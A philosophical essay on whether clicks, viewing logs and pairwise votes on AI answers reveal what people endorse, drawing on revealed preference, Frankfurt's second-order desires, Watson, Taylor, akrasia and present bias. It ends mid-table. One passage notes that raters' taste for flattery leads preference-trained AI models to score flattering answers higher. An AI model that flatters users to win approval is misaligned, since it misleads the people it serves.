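# Desire, addiction and endorsed value in choice and comparison data

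## What clicks, choices and comparisons record

Many computer systems estimate what people want from what they do. A recommender system, which picks the videos, posts or products a user sees from a very large stock, learns from clicks, viewing time and purchases. Companies that build AI assistants show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the assistant on the votes. Some researchers in economics, philosophy and AI have long argued that such data alone cannot show whether someone acted on a value they would stand by after thinking it over, or on a craving, a habit or a moment's distraction. The difference matters because the system then supplies more of whatever scored well.

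Philosophers describe the difference in terms of endorsement. A person endorses a desire when, on reflection, they approve of having it and acting on it. People have many strong desires they don't endorse. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example is an addict who takes the drug while wishing not to want it. Someone who scrolls until one in the morning may be in a milder version of that position, or may be glad they spent the evening that way.

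### From a log entry to a score

Each raw entry records a user, an item, a time, and an event such as a click, a purchase, a reply or twelve seconds of viewing. It does not record why the user acted. Engineers train a model on very large numbers of these entries to predict the same events for items the user has not yet seen, and use the predictions to compute a score.

The philosopher Étienne Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, sets out the usual sequence on social media, following a description by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray. The platform first removes or flags posts that break its rules. A fast filter then cuts what may be millions of remaining items to about 500 that might plausibly interest this user. A ranking model scores each of the 500, and a last pass adjusts the order, for example so that one account does not fill the screen. A simplified scoring formula looks like this:

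$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Value} = {} & 1\cdot P(\text{like}) + 3\cdot P(\text{comment}) + 10\cdot P(\text{share}) + 4\cdot(\text{expected dwell time}) \\
& - 6\cdot P(\text{fake account}) - 7\cdot P(\text{low-quality news}) - 10\cdot P(\text{clickbait})
\end{aligned}
$$

Dwell time is the time a user spends on an item. The company, not the user's behaviour, sets the weights, which here make a 1% chance of a share add as much as a 10% chance of a like. The three subtracted terms estimate facts about the post, which is why Brown accepts that no real platform ranks on engagement alone. The added terms, though, all predict behaviour, based most heavily on the past behaviour of the user and of people with similar histories.

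Votes between two AI answers go through a different calculation. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the choice model that AI researchers most often use, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its expected utility. For two answers, A and B, it comes to this:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(U(A)-U(B))}}$$

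U is the score, and β sets how reliably people pick the higher-scoring answer. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come close to picking the higher-scoring answer every time. If β is 1 and 73 of 100 raters favour A over B, then A scores about one point above B. If 73 of 100 also favour B over C, then A scores about two points above C, and the model predicts that about 88 of 100 raters would favour A over C, though nobody has compared them. In practice, a neural network learns to assign such a score to any answer, and the developer trains the assistant to produce answers that score high.

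This model allows only for random mistakes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people also depart from their own best option in systematic ways. If raters have a weakness for flattery, for example, it pushes their votes in the same direction every time, so the model cannot treat it as noise and gives the flattering answer a higher U.

### Revealed preference

Both calculations rest on a method that economists call revealed preference, which infers what someone prefers from what they choose when other options are available. Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938, hoping to define preference through choice, without claims about mental states. If a shopper takes X when Y was on offer, X counts as at least as good as Y for that shopper. The method requires choices to be consistent, a condition called the weak axiom of revealed preference. Someone who picks X from a menu that includes Y must not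 pick Y over X from any other menu that contains both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and takes nothing out of politeness. If there were also an orange, she would take the apple. This breaks the axiom, because adding the orange reverses her choice between the apple and nothing. Erna isn't confused, however. Taking the apple is a different act when it is the last fruit, and a record that lists only the items leaves this out.

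Da Silva and Bonini point out in *Revealed Preference and Order Representation* that choices can also fail to form a ranking even when the person never reverses a choice. If someone picks apple over orange, orange over pear, and pear over apple, no two of these choices contradict each other, but no order from best to worst fits all three. A pairwise-comparison model would still score the fruits. It would rate them equal and treat the choices as due to chance.

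For clicks and votes, the choices that satisfy the axiom matter more. A smoker who buys a pack every morning and never takes the chewing gum instead satisfies it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) observed in *Rational Fools* that anyone who chooses consistently, whether an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant, will appear under these definitions to be maximising their own utility. The theory explains behaviour by preferences and then defines the preferences by behaviour. Sen granted that the theory is not empty, because inconsistent choices could refute it. But passing the test shows only that a person's choices are consistent.

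In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Joe Edelman (2021) recalls that Samuelson warned in 1938 that nothing in his paper addressed welfare economics, the study of how well off people are, except by exposing confusion in the older theory. Inferring that something is good for a person because she chose it therefore needs further support. Researchers who build learning systems have often made this inference without much comment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that many papers on recommendation assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and rely heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in.

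### Six explanations of one view

An example from Brown shows what viewing data can leave out. Someone scrolls down a feed, skips video x, and stops at video y for twelve seconds. The makers of both videos designed them to catch attention, but only y succeeded. Brown lists six things that may have been happening, and the right-hand column below adds what each would imply for the next recommendation.

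| What was going on | What it would make sense to show next |
|---|---|
| The viewer generally enjoys videos like y and wants more of them | More like y |
| y caught the viewer's eye, and they have no preference between the two kinds | Either kind |
| y caught the viewer's eye, but they think such videos a waste of time and would rather have videos like x | More like x |
| y caught the viewer's eye, but they think both kinds a waste of time | Some third kind, z |
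| The viewer was not watching; they stopped scrolling because their spouse was talking to them | Nothing follows |
| The viewer hate-watched y and wants no more of it | Anything but y |

All six leave the same entry: x skipped, y viewed for twelve seconds. A system that works from viewing time will tend to serve more of y in every case. This suits a viewer who enjoys such videos and doesn't harm one who is indifferent. Brown adds that such viewing barely counts as a decision, since someone who pauses because something flashy caught their eye has not really chosen to watch it. Revealed preference, by contrast, is inferred from choices.

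Real logs hold far more than one entry, and repetition solves part of the problem. A spouse interrupts more or less at random, so over several hundred views the interruptions spread across every kind of video and stop counting in favour of y. But a viewer who thinks flashy videos are a waste of time will keep stopping at them, and several hundred of their entries may look just like those of someone who loves the genre. Richer signals do not always help either. A hate-watcher may well leave an angry comment, and in the simplified formula a comment raises a post's score three times as much as an equally probable like, whatever the comment's tone.

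### The argument in premises

The argument that runs through this literature can be put in five steps, the fourth of which is the conclusion about records and the fifth an extension of it:

1. The record holds an option that someone took in a particular setting.
2. The same record can come from an endorsed value, a craving, a habit, inattention or social pressure.
3. What a system ought to serve is what the person endorses.
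4. So the record alone does not tell a system what to serve.
5. Answers to other kinds of question are behaviour too, so changing the format does not by itself escape the problem.

Clicks, choices and comparisons record which option someone took in a particular setting, and Erna's apple shows why the setting matters. It matters more in a feed, because the system that learns from the choice also selected the options.

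The claim that one record can have many sources goes back to Sen, who made it in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and again in 1977. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette, who may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. An observer cannot tell which. Sen objected that inferring preference from choice "presumes both too little and too much": too little because there are other ways to learn about people's preferences, and too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, only one of which is the person's own welfare.

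The same point holds for votes on AI answers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) note that "preference" can mean a disposition to choose one thing over another, a liking for it, or a judgment in its favour, all things considered. A vote for answer A could express any of these. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) extends the criticism to institutions as well as AI systems. It argues that revealed preferences bundle together impulse purchases, social pressure, addiction and values, with no way to tell them apart. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether ambition or other people's expectations drove the choice. Tan Zhi-Xuan and Matija Franklin worked on both papers, so the two criticisms are not fully independent.

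The premise that a system ought to serve what people endorse is different in kind, because no log could confirm or refute it. A strict behaviourist could resist it by holding that a preference is only a pattern of choice, so the record has missed nothing. But then the fact that someone has a preference is not yet a reason to supply what they chose, and Samuelson's warning applies in full. A more common worry is paternalism. Edelman, though a critic of revealed preference, states it fairly: if people know best how to run their own lives, their choices look like the final proof of what they intend, and anyone who sets those choices aside risks imposing "better values" from above. A reader who finds this decisive will reject the premise, and the conclusion about what to serve will not follow, even if the account of a click's many sources is correct.

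Sen thought one could respect people and still look beyond their choices. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), he proposed adding a ranking of preference rankings. A smoker could then rank a non-smoker's tastes above their own, though their tobacco purchases would stay the same.

The last step concerns the obvious remedy of asking people what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two ways of taking their answers, either as reports from people with privileged access to their own minds or as more conduct, "verbal or writing behaviour". Taken as conduct, a survey reply has as many possible sources as a click, including haste, the wording of the question and a wish to look sensible. Sen was more hopeful and named introspection and discussion among the sources that choice data lack. The two positions are closer than they look, because the premise is only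 that a new format does not escape the problem *by itself*. Asking "do you want more videos like this?" can separate several of Brown's six viewers if people answer from reflection, but the reply alone cannot confirm that they did.

Behaviour still carries information. Edelman gives a good account of why revealed preference is so hard to displace. Choices are fine-grained and reflect local circumstances that no outsider knows. They record the trade-offs people make when something is at stake, which may differ from the ones they profess. They cover almost every part of life, leave trails that others can check, and give a say to people who are neither introspective nor eloquent. A twelve-second view is also worth something, since it makes it less likely that the video didn't interest the viewer. How much it is worth depends on what else is known. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform surveyed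 a sample of viewers and found that they were glad of 70 of every 100 such views. Each later twelve-second view would then be fair evidence of a welcome video, and the platform could use it without asking again. But the figure of 70 would be only as reliable as the survey answers.

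## Second-order desires and what it means to endorse a want

The survey in that example asked viewers whether they were glad of what they had watched. Gladness is a sign that someone endorses a choice, but philosophers disagree about what endorsement is. The best-known account is Harry Frankfurt's, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Gary Watson's anthology *Free Will* (1982) includes that essay and two that disagree with it, Watson's own *Free Agency* (1975) and Charles Taylor's *Responsibility for Self* (1976). All three philosophers asked what makes an action or a desire fully a person's own, given that people often act on desires they wish they didn't have.

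### Frankfurt's levels of desire

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as smoke, sleep or open an app. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not have a first-order desire. Frankfurt thought that many animals have first-order desires but that only humans appear to have second-order ones.

A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for the drug so that he can understand his patients better. He doesn't want to take the drug, and he might even make sure that he couldn't. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone to act that person's *will*, and wanting a certain desire to be one's will a *second-order volition*. The doctor has no second-order volition to take the drug, but a man who wants his desire to concentrate on his work to be the one that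 moves him does have a second-order volition. If he reads the news all morning instead, his will is not the will he wants, even though he still wants to concentrate.

A person who forms a second-order volition sides with one of his desires and withdraws from its rival. Frankfurt calls this identifying with a desire, his term for endorsing it. He sets very few conditions on it. A person may form a second-order volition for moral reasons, for other reasons or on a whim. It need not involve a struggle, because some people who want to be kind are kind without forethought or effort.

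Frankfurt calls a creature with desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and small children are wantons, and adults can be too, some of the time. A wanton may be clever and may plan carefully how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

### Three addicts, one record

Frankfurt illustrates the account with three drug addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to overcome it, but always fails. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and wouldn't change it. The wanton addict takes the drug because that is his strongest desire, and he never considers whether he wants it to be. Frankfurt stipulates that all three have the same physical condition and that none of them can resist the drug.

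If a clinic recorded only the time and size of each dose, the records of Frankfurt's unwilling, willing and wanton addicts could be identical. The unwilling addict's hatred of the drug never prevents a dose. The willing addict's approval never adds one, because his addiction would lead him to take the same doses without it. Frankfurt says that the willing addict's desire is overdetermined, meaning that it moves him both because he is addicted and because he wants it to.

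The differences lie in what each man would do if things were otherwise.

| Addict | His view of the craving | What he would do if it faded |
|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Hates it | Stop taking the drug, and try to keep the craving from coming back |
| Willing | Delighted with it | Take steps to bring it back |
| Wanton | Has none | Follow whichever desire was then strongest |

Frankfurt discusses a fading craving only in the case of the willing addict, who would do whatever he could to renew it. The other two entries follow from what he says about the men.

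A clinic could try to produce these conditions by offering each man a pill that ends the craving. The unwilling addict would take it, and the willing addict would refuse. The wanton is harder to predict. He might take the pill because he is short of money that day, or refuse it because it tastes bitter, and next week he might do the opposite. A single choice would therefore not show whether a man was a wanton, but repeated offers might, if his answers kept changing with his other desires.

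A fuller record of ordinary behaviour would help up to a point. The unwilling addict tries everything, so the clinic might learn that he had booked appointments, flushed away his supply or asked a friend to hold his money. But Frankfurt allows that a wanton can also have conflicting desires, such as a conditioned aversion to the drug. Such a wanton might also flush away his supply one morning, because the aversion was stronger then. Telling the willing addict from a wanton with no such conflict is harder still, since neither resists. Real cravings are rarely as uniform as those Frankfurt describes, and how far real addicts can resist them is a question for theories of addiction.

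### Watson on valuing and desiring

Watson argued, against Frankfurt, that the difference lies in where a motive comes from. Some motives come from judging that a thing is good or worth doing, which Watson calls valuing. Others, such as hunger, lust and rage, arise regardless of what the person judges good or worth doing. He took this division from Plato and set it against David Hume's view that reason only works out how to get what we already desire. "What I most want" can therefore mean either what I desire most strongly or what I value most.

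Sometimes people desire what they do not value at all. Watson's example is a squash player who is losing badly and feels an urge to smash his opponent in the face with the racket. He sees no merit in doing it, not even a small merit outweighed by other considerations. More often, people value what they desire, but desire it far more strongly than that value warrants.

People with opposite values can also behave the same way. Watson describes a man who chooses celibacy as the most fulfilling life for him but admits that he is giving up something good. Another man thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil and sees no loss in resisting them. If both abstain, a record of their behaviour would not show that only the first man values what he gives up.

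Appetite and value don't have to conflict. Most people value meals partly because they get hungry, and would be sorry if tasteless capsules replaced food. Someone can value an evening of silly videos in the same way, as a pleasure worth having.

Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that they would put forward, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that it is something of a fiction that most people have worked these out. He also warns that two other things can be mistaken for values. A strong desire may make its object seem worthwhile, but only while the desire lasts. Upbringing can also leave someone feeling guilty about something they do not think is wrong. For example, a person raised to believe that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after deciding that nothing justifies staying married.

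Watson concedes that it will not be easy to draw his distinction "in behavioural terms". To value something is partly to want it, and to want it is to be disposed to try to get it, so someone who values a thing and someone who merely desires it will often do the same. Behaviour can still count against a claim about values. If a man says he values his friendships but never feels any inclination to see his friends, even when he easily could, he probably doesn't value them.

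### Taylor on worthy and unworthy wants

Taylor agreed with Frankfurt that people can evaluate their own desires, and he distinguished two ways of doing it. A hungry swimmer who puts off lunch so that he can both swim and eat is only weighing one desire against another. He objects to neither and would satisfy both at once if he could. Taylor calls someone who evaluates only in this way a simple weigher. In strong evaluation, a person judges the desire itself as noble or base, courageous or cowardly, profound or superficial. Someone who refuses to run away because running would be cowardly rejects the desire to run as unworthy of him, not because it would take time from other pleasures.

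The two kinds of evaluation can apply to the same struggle. Taylor imagines a man fighting a habit of overeating. He may think that his appetites are degrading him, or that too much cake raises his cholesterol and makes it hard to climb stairs. A harmless cake would remove the medical concern but not the moral one.

Taylor holds that putting an evaluation into words can change it, which matters to anyone who asks people about their values. If someone persuades the overeater to think only of his cholesterol, he stops struggling for his dignity and starts looking after his health. Some descriptions are still better than others, since Taylor insists that people can be deluded about what they care about. But even a false description may shape what a person goes on to want.

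### Gossip videos and shame

Suppose a woman watches celebrity-gossip videos for an hour every night. When she is alone, she enjoys them and doesn't think any more about it. When the subject comes up among friends, she is ashamed and says she hardly ever watches. Her viewing history looks like that of a devoted fan.

On Frankfurt's account, the question is whether she wants this desire to move her. Her shame doesn't settle that, because she may only want her friends not to find out. Suppose someone privately offered her a choice between a guarantee that nobody would ever learn what she watches and a painless way to lose her taste for gossip. If she takes the guarantee, the shame was probably about her reputation. If she would rather lose the taste, even though she could have kept watching in secret, she has a second-order volition against it. She may also have no view until somebody asks,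 in which case she is a wanton about gossip videos until then.

On Watson's account, what she says at either of those times is poor evidence of what she values. Late at night, her desire for the videos may distort her judgement. In company, her shame may come from an upbringing in which such things were considered vulgar, rather than from her own judgement. What she would say in a cool moment, perhaps alone on a Sunday morning, is better evidence. If she would call the videos a harmless pleasure, she values them. If she would say that twenty minutes is fine and an hour is too much, she still values them, but less than she desires them, and on reflection she would choose about a third of her viewing.

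On Taylor's account, the words she uses matter. If her only complaint is that she loses sleep, she is weighing the habit against sleep, and starting earlier would solve the problem. If she thinks it mean to enjoy the humiliation of strangers, no change of schedule will help. Even then, her shame doesn't settle whether she endorses the habit. Taylor notes that people can go on feeling guilty about something they judge, on the fullest reflection, to be perfectly all right. But an evening with friends may be the only time she looks at the habit honestly.

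Accounts of endorsement can give different verdicts on the same person even when nobody disputes the facts. Suppose someone thinks the videos she watches are petty and not worth an hour of anyone's life, yet wants, without reservation, to keep being drawn to them. She endorses the desire by Frankfurt's 1971 standard, but she does not value what she is doing by Watson's 1975 standard, and in Taylor's terms she judges the want unworthy.

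### Why should a second-order desire count for more?

The main objection to Frankfurt came from Watson, who pointed out that a second-order desire is just another desire. The unwilling addict desires the drug, desires to abstain, and desires that his desire to abstain should win. It is not clear why the third desire should count as *his* view any more than the other two. He might not care which of his second-order desires prevails, just as the wanton doesn't care which of his first-order desires does. A third-order desire could settle the matter only if something gave it authority, and the same problem would arise at every higher order. So Frankfurt had to explain where the series stops and why the desire at that point has authority over the rest.

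Frankfurt anticipated the question of where the series of higher-order desires stops. He wrote in 1971 that when a person commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If a man wholly wants to be moved by his desire to work, and someone asks whether he also wants to want that, he can properly reply that the question does not arise. Watson found this arbitrary, because refusing to consider further questions does not settle them. He also argued that if commitment gives a desire its authority, the levels are unnecessary, because people mostly commit themselves to courses of action. They ask what is worth doing, and their preferences about their own motives follow from the answer. This seems right about ordinary decisions, such as whether to move house. It fits the unwilling addict less well, because he has already decided what is worth doing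 and his own desire is the obstacle.

Peeters (2016), in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, traces the replies that followed. In 1988 Frankfurt admitted that his talk of "resounding" was obscure and compared commitment to checking a sum. Someone adding up a column of figures could keep checking forever, but it isn't arbitrary to stop once the results agree and there is no reason to expect another check to give a different result. Similarly, a person can stop evaluating a desire when no conflict or doubt remains, and by deciding on the desire he makes it fully his own.

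The comparison with checking a sum shows that stopping can be reasonable. It is less useful for explaining why the decision has authority, because a sum has a correct answer that does not depend on the person checking it, while Frankfurt holds that the decision determines what the person really wants. If there is a fact about what is worth wanting, and checking brings people closer to it, then the judgement of worth has the authority, much as Watson said. The comparison also doesn't help the woman who watches gossip videos, because she can predict that the next conversation with her friends will reopen the question.

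Frankfurt's ideal is wholeheartedness, a will that is not divided against itself, but several critics have doubted that this is always good. The philosopher David Velleman, whose argument Peeters reports, discussed Sigmund Freud's "Rat Man", a patient who both loved and hated his father. Velleman argued that the patient fell ill because he disowned the hatred, which is close to what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt answered that repressing a desire means hiding it from oneself, whereas a person can reject a desire and remain fully aware of it. The two differ in principle, but a person who says "that isn't really me" may be doing either. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, argue that being of two minds sometimes makes a person's life go better.

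Frankfurt revised his account again in *The Faintest Passion* (1992). He proposed that a person endorses a desire when they are satisfied with it, meaning that they have no tendency to change their condition. Satisfaction requires no further belief, feeling or decision. This ends the regress, because satisfaction is not another desire that would itself need approval. But a depressed or bored person may also have no tendency to change anything. Velleman raised the case of depression, and Peeters adds that a satisfied person starts to look like a wanton. Frankfurt's defence was that the satisfied person's lack of resistance is itself reflective. Peeters doubts that an absence can be reflective, and Frankfurt does need to explain how it can.

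By the time of the lectures published as *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (Frankfurt 2005), Frankfurt accepted much of this consequence. He describes endorsement as largely the default, so effortless that people seldom notice it. A person can make a desire their own by consenting to it either with approval or "in weary resignation". The exceptions are desires that a person rejects outright and refuses to count as reasons. If such a desire moves the person to act anyway, he says, it rules them like a tyrant, without legitimate authority.

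This last version no longer depends on higher desires outranking lower ones, the idea Watson criticized, but it makes endorsement mean much less. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Frankfurt's later notion amounts to acceptance, which a person can give to a desire they think trivial or do not approve of. Frankfurt also says that accepting a desire only gives it some place in a person's priorities, possibly a very low one. So the gossip viewer who has stopped fighting her habit endorses it in his sense, but she may not want an hour of gossip every night.

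*Rationality and the Structure of the Self* raises a version of the same objection to Watson's account, arguing that he only moves the regress from desires to values unless he can say what makes a person's values rational. His 1975 paper contains a partial reply: a person can reject some of their values only by relying on others, so nobody can reject all of them at once. This shows that everyone must start from some values, but not that those values are the right ones. Taylor does not try to end the regress, since he thinks people can always re-examine even their deepest evaluations, with no fixed yardstick, and so can revise whatever they endorse. None of these accounts alone rules out that someone else manipulated a person into their second-order desires or values.

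### What a data collector would need to observe

By Frankfurt's 1971 standard, a data collector would need to know which desires people want to act on. Asking "Would you rather not feel drawn to these videos?" gets closer to that than asking "Do you want more of these videos?", because an unwilling addict could truthfully answer yes to the second question. Frankfurt allows that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires, so the collector would also want to see what they do when the craving weakens. A platform could stop showing someone gossip videos, wait until her craving had faded, and then record whether she went looking for them, since an earlier search could come from the craving itself.

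By his later standard, the collector would look for resistance, such as deleting the app, hiding a channel or setting a time limit. Each of these is evidence that the user has not simply accepted the desire. But the users who show no resistance would include both contented people and people who have given up, and could easily include depressed people too.

Watson's account requires judgements of worth, made when neither the desire nor an audience is likely to distort them. The collector would need to ask more than once. If a user calls the videos worthwhile only while she is watching them, the desire is probably influencing her judgement. If she condemns them only in front of friends, the cause may be upbringing or embarrassment. The collector would also need to ask for reasons, because a person who feels guilty out of habit may give the same rating as a person who thinks the videos are harmful.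 Finally, the collector could check whether she ever acts on the values she professes, since a total lack of inclination to do so would be evidence that she doesn't hold them.

Taylor's account is the hardest to turn into data. A vote for one AI answer over another records that the rater favoured it, which is all a simple weigher could report. It does not record whether the rater thought the losing answer slightly less useful or found it contemptible. To learn that, a data collector would need the rater's own words, including the terms they use to contrast the two answers. Asking for them may also change what the rater thinks. Brown gives the example of a lawyer who took up the profession to please her parents, and who realises she wants to be a painter only after a colleague asks whether she always pictured herself in law. An interviewer would have recorded a different answer the day before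 the colleague's question, and might have needed to return a few weeks later to find out whether the new one had lasted.

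## Weakness of will and addiction

Frankfurt's unwilling addict cannot resist the drug, but most people who watch one more video than they meant to could have stopped, and some of them think while watching that they should stop. Philosophers use the term akrasia, or weakness of will, for this kind of free and intentional action against one's own judgment of what is better. If akrasia happens, even a free and deliberate choice can be a poor guide to what a person thinks best.

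### Whether anyone acts against their own judgment

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates claims that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. On his view, someone who seems to do so must have misjudged which course was better.

The philosopher R. M. Hare defended a modern version of this view in the 1950s and 1960s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out his argument. Hare held that the function of a judgment about what one ought to do is to guide conduct, so it must imply an answer to the question "What shall I do?" The answer is a command to oneself, such as "Let me go to bed". He thought that anyone who sincerely accepts such a command carries it out if able to. On his view, then, a man who stays up when he could go to bed does not really judge that he ought to go to bed. Hare concluded that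 the surest way to learn someone's moral principles would be to study what he did, which in effect applies the method of revealed preference to values.

Hare explained away apparent cases of akrasia in two ways. Some people are unable to do what they think best, like Medea in the Greek myth, whom Hare considered helpless against her emotions. Others use "ought" in what he called an inverted-commas sense, meaning only that most people, or the people whose opinions count, would say they ought to. The woman who tells her friends that she should watch less celebrity gossip may mean only this.

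Both things happen, but they don't seem to cover every case. J. L. Austin imagined a college dinner where an ice-cream dessert is cut into exactly one portion per diner, and he takes two. He doesn't snatch them or lose control of himself. "We often succumb to temptation with calm and even with finesse," he wrote.

### Davidson's three principles

Donald Davidson was certain that akrasia occurs. In *How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970) he asked why it nevertheless looks impossible, and traced the difficulty to three claims that are each plausible and seem inconsistent together:

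- P1: If someone wants to do one thing more than another, and believes they are free to do either, they will do the thing they want more, if they do either intentionally.
- P2: If someone judges one thing better than another, they want to do it more.
- P3: People sometimes act against their own judgment of what is better.

P1 is close to revealed preference. Suppose a viewer intentionally starts another video while believing that she is free to stop. P1 implies that she did not want to stop more than she wanted to watch, which is roughly what an economist would infer from her choice. But P1 applies only if the action is intentional and the person believes the alternative is open to them, and neither condition can be confirmed from a viewing log. A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first condition with a parent who decides not to turn on the light when checking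 on a sleeping baby, then sneezes and hits the switch. Brown's viewer whose spouse interrupted the scrolling is a similar case.

P2 links wanting to judging, so if the viewer did not want to stop more than she wanted to watch, she did not judge that stopping was better. Together, P1 and P2 make a log entry evidence of what the viewer thinks best. The argument that clicks do not show what people endorse is incompatible with P2, because it depends on the claim that people can judge one thing better and want another more.

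Watson's distinction between desiring and valuing explains why P1 and P2 are both tempting. If "wants more" means "desires more strongly", P1 is plausible, but P2 is often false. If it means "values more highly", P2 is nearly true by definition, but P1 fails whenever someone gives in to a desire that conflicts with their values. The inference from what people do to what they judge best works only if "wants" keeps one meaning, and no single meaning makes both principles reliable.

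Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing conditional from unconditional judgments. "In the light of everything I have considered, stopping is better" is conditional, because it is relative to the reasons considered. "Stopping is better" is unconditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a person who has made only the conditional judgment to Hercule Poirot, who may see that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without yet concluding that Mustard is guilty. P2 links wanting only to unconditional judgments, so a person can act against a conditional judgment without violating P2. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a woman eats a cake because it is delicious, although she thinks her health is a weightier reason not to. Davidson thought such a person irrational, because she violates the principle of continence, which is that one should do what one judges best on all the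 available relevant reasons.

On Davidson's account, an intentional choice reveals an unconditional judgment, at least in the moment. It does not reveal how the person weighed all the reasons, which is much closer to what endorsement on reflection means. So even a philosopher who accepted P2 would need more than the choice to learn what the person endorsed.

Many later philosophers thought that Davidson had left out real cases. Michael Bratman described Sam, who is depressed and well into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink. Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking." Sam seems to have reached the unconditional judgment and to be acting against it, which P1 and P2 together rule out. Alfred Mele's explanation is that the strength of a desire may not match the person's evaluation of its object, particularly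 when the reward is close at hand.

One objection to Mele's view is that if judgment and motivation were entirely separate, acting against one's overall judgment would be no stranger than choosing the more expensive of two holidays. It does seem strange, because people usually deliberate in order to decide what to do. The most reasonable position is that judgment normally guides action but sometimes fails to, more often when a reward is near. If so, choices are evidence of what people think best, but weaker evidence in cases like staying up late when the next video is already loading.

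A person's better judgment can also be mistaken. Nomy Arpaly describes Emily, who has always thought that she should finish a doctorate in chemistry and discounts her growing sadness and restlessness each time she reviews the decision. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgment but has very good reasons to quit. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily still reasons badly, since she ignores her own conclusion. Even if they are right, her behaviour would be a better guide than her judgment to what suits her.

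### Broken resolutions and irresistible desires

Richard Holton (1999) argued that weakness of will, as most people understand it, involves abandoning a resolution and is different from akrasia. A resolution is an intention formed in order to withstand desires that the person expects to have later. Suppose someone resolves on Monday to run five miles on Tuesday because she knows she will feel lazy. She is weak-willed if she stays at home on Tuesday because she feels lazy, but not if she stays at home because she broke her leg that morning.

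A person can break a resolution without akrasia. Suppose a man resolves at dinner to stop watching videos at eleven. If he carries on past eleven while still thinking that he should stop, he is akratic and also breaks his resolution. If he instead persuades himself that tomorrow's meeting doesn't matter, he no longer acts against his judgment, but he still abandons his resolution to the very kind of desire it was meant to defeat. Alison McIntyre (2006) argued that persuading oneself in this way is typically worse than giving in while still thinking that one shouldn't.

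Holton's version of weakness of will is easier to observe than akrasia. Akrasia is a conflict between an action and a judgment held at the same time, and there may be no record of the judgment. A resolution comes earlier, and the person may have written it down, told a friend or set a timer. A record of the resolution and the later behaviour would show that the person did not do what they had planned, but not that they were weak, because people often have good reasons to change a plan, and some resolutions are foolish. Holton's example of a foolish one is resolving to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. He thought no purely descriptive test could identify weakness of will, because one must also ask whether it was reasonable to drop the resolution.

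Watson raised a different difficulty in *Skepticism About Weakness of Will* (1977). The usual view is that a weak person could have resisted the desire and a compulsive person could not. Watson asked why the weak person didn't resist. If she decided that resisting was not worth the effort, she seems to have changed her mind about what was best. If she still thought it best to resist, and tried, it is hard to see what explains her failure except that she was unable to resist, which makes her resemble the compulsive person. Watson proposed that weak people give in to desires that someone with a normal degree of self-control could resist, while compulsive people have desires that even someone with normal self-control could not resist.

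If Watson is right, the difference between weakness and compulsion depends on a comparison with other people, so someone's own history of giving in, however long, would not settle which it was. His argument is open to challenge, because people can apparently fail to use an ability they have. A pianist who plays a wrong note, for example, has not lost the ability to play the right one. But this reply does not help an observer tell weakness from compulsion either, since an unused ability and a missing one can produce the same behaviour.

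### Present bias, with numbers

Economists have a simple model of how someone can sincerely plan one thing and then do another. Suppose a late-night video gives a viewer 6 units of enjoyment and leaves her with 10 units of tiredness the next day. In the model, she counts anything happening now in full and multiplies every future amount by 0.5.

The evening before, the enjoyment and the tiredness are both in the future. The video is worth 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 to her, so she plans to stop before it. The next night, the enjoyment is immediate and only the tiredness is in the future. The video is now worth 6 − (0.5 × 10) = 1, so she watches it. She has learned nothing new in between, and the amounts of enjoyment and tiredness have not changed.

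The general form, which the economist David Laibson introduced to the study of saving in 1997, is

$$
U_t + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{T-t} \delta^{i}\, U_{t+i}
$$

where $U_t$ is the enjoyment at time $t$ and $T$ is the last period. The factor $\delta$ discounts each further period by the same proportion, and $\beta$ puts an extra discount on everything that is not happening now. In the example, $\delta$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. A $\beta$ below 1 is called present bias. Any $\beta$ below 0.6 would make this viewer watch, because ten times $\beta$ would then be less than 6.

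Impatience alone does not cause such reversals. The table compares the viewer with someone who has no present bias but halves the value of everything for each day of delay, and with someone who does not discount at all.

| Viewer | Value of the video the evening before | Value in the moment | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present-biased | 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Plans to stop, then watches |
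| Steadily impatient | (0.5 × 6) − (0.25 × 10) = 0.5 | 6 − 5 = 1 | Plans to watch, and does |
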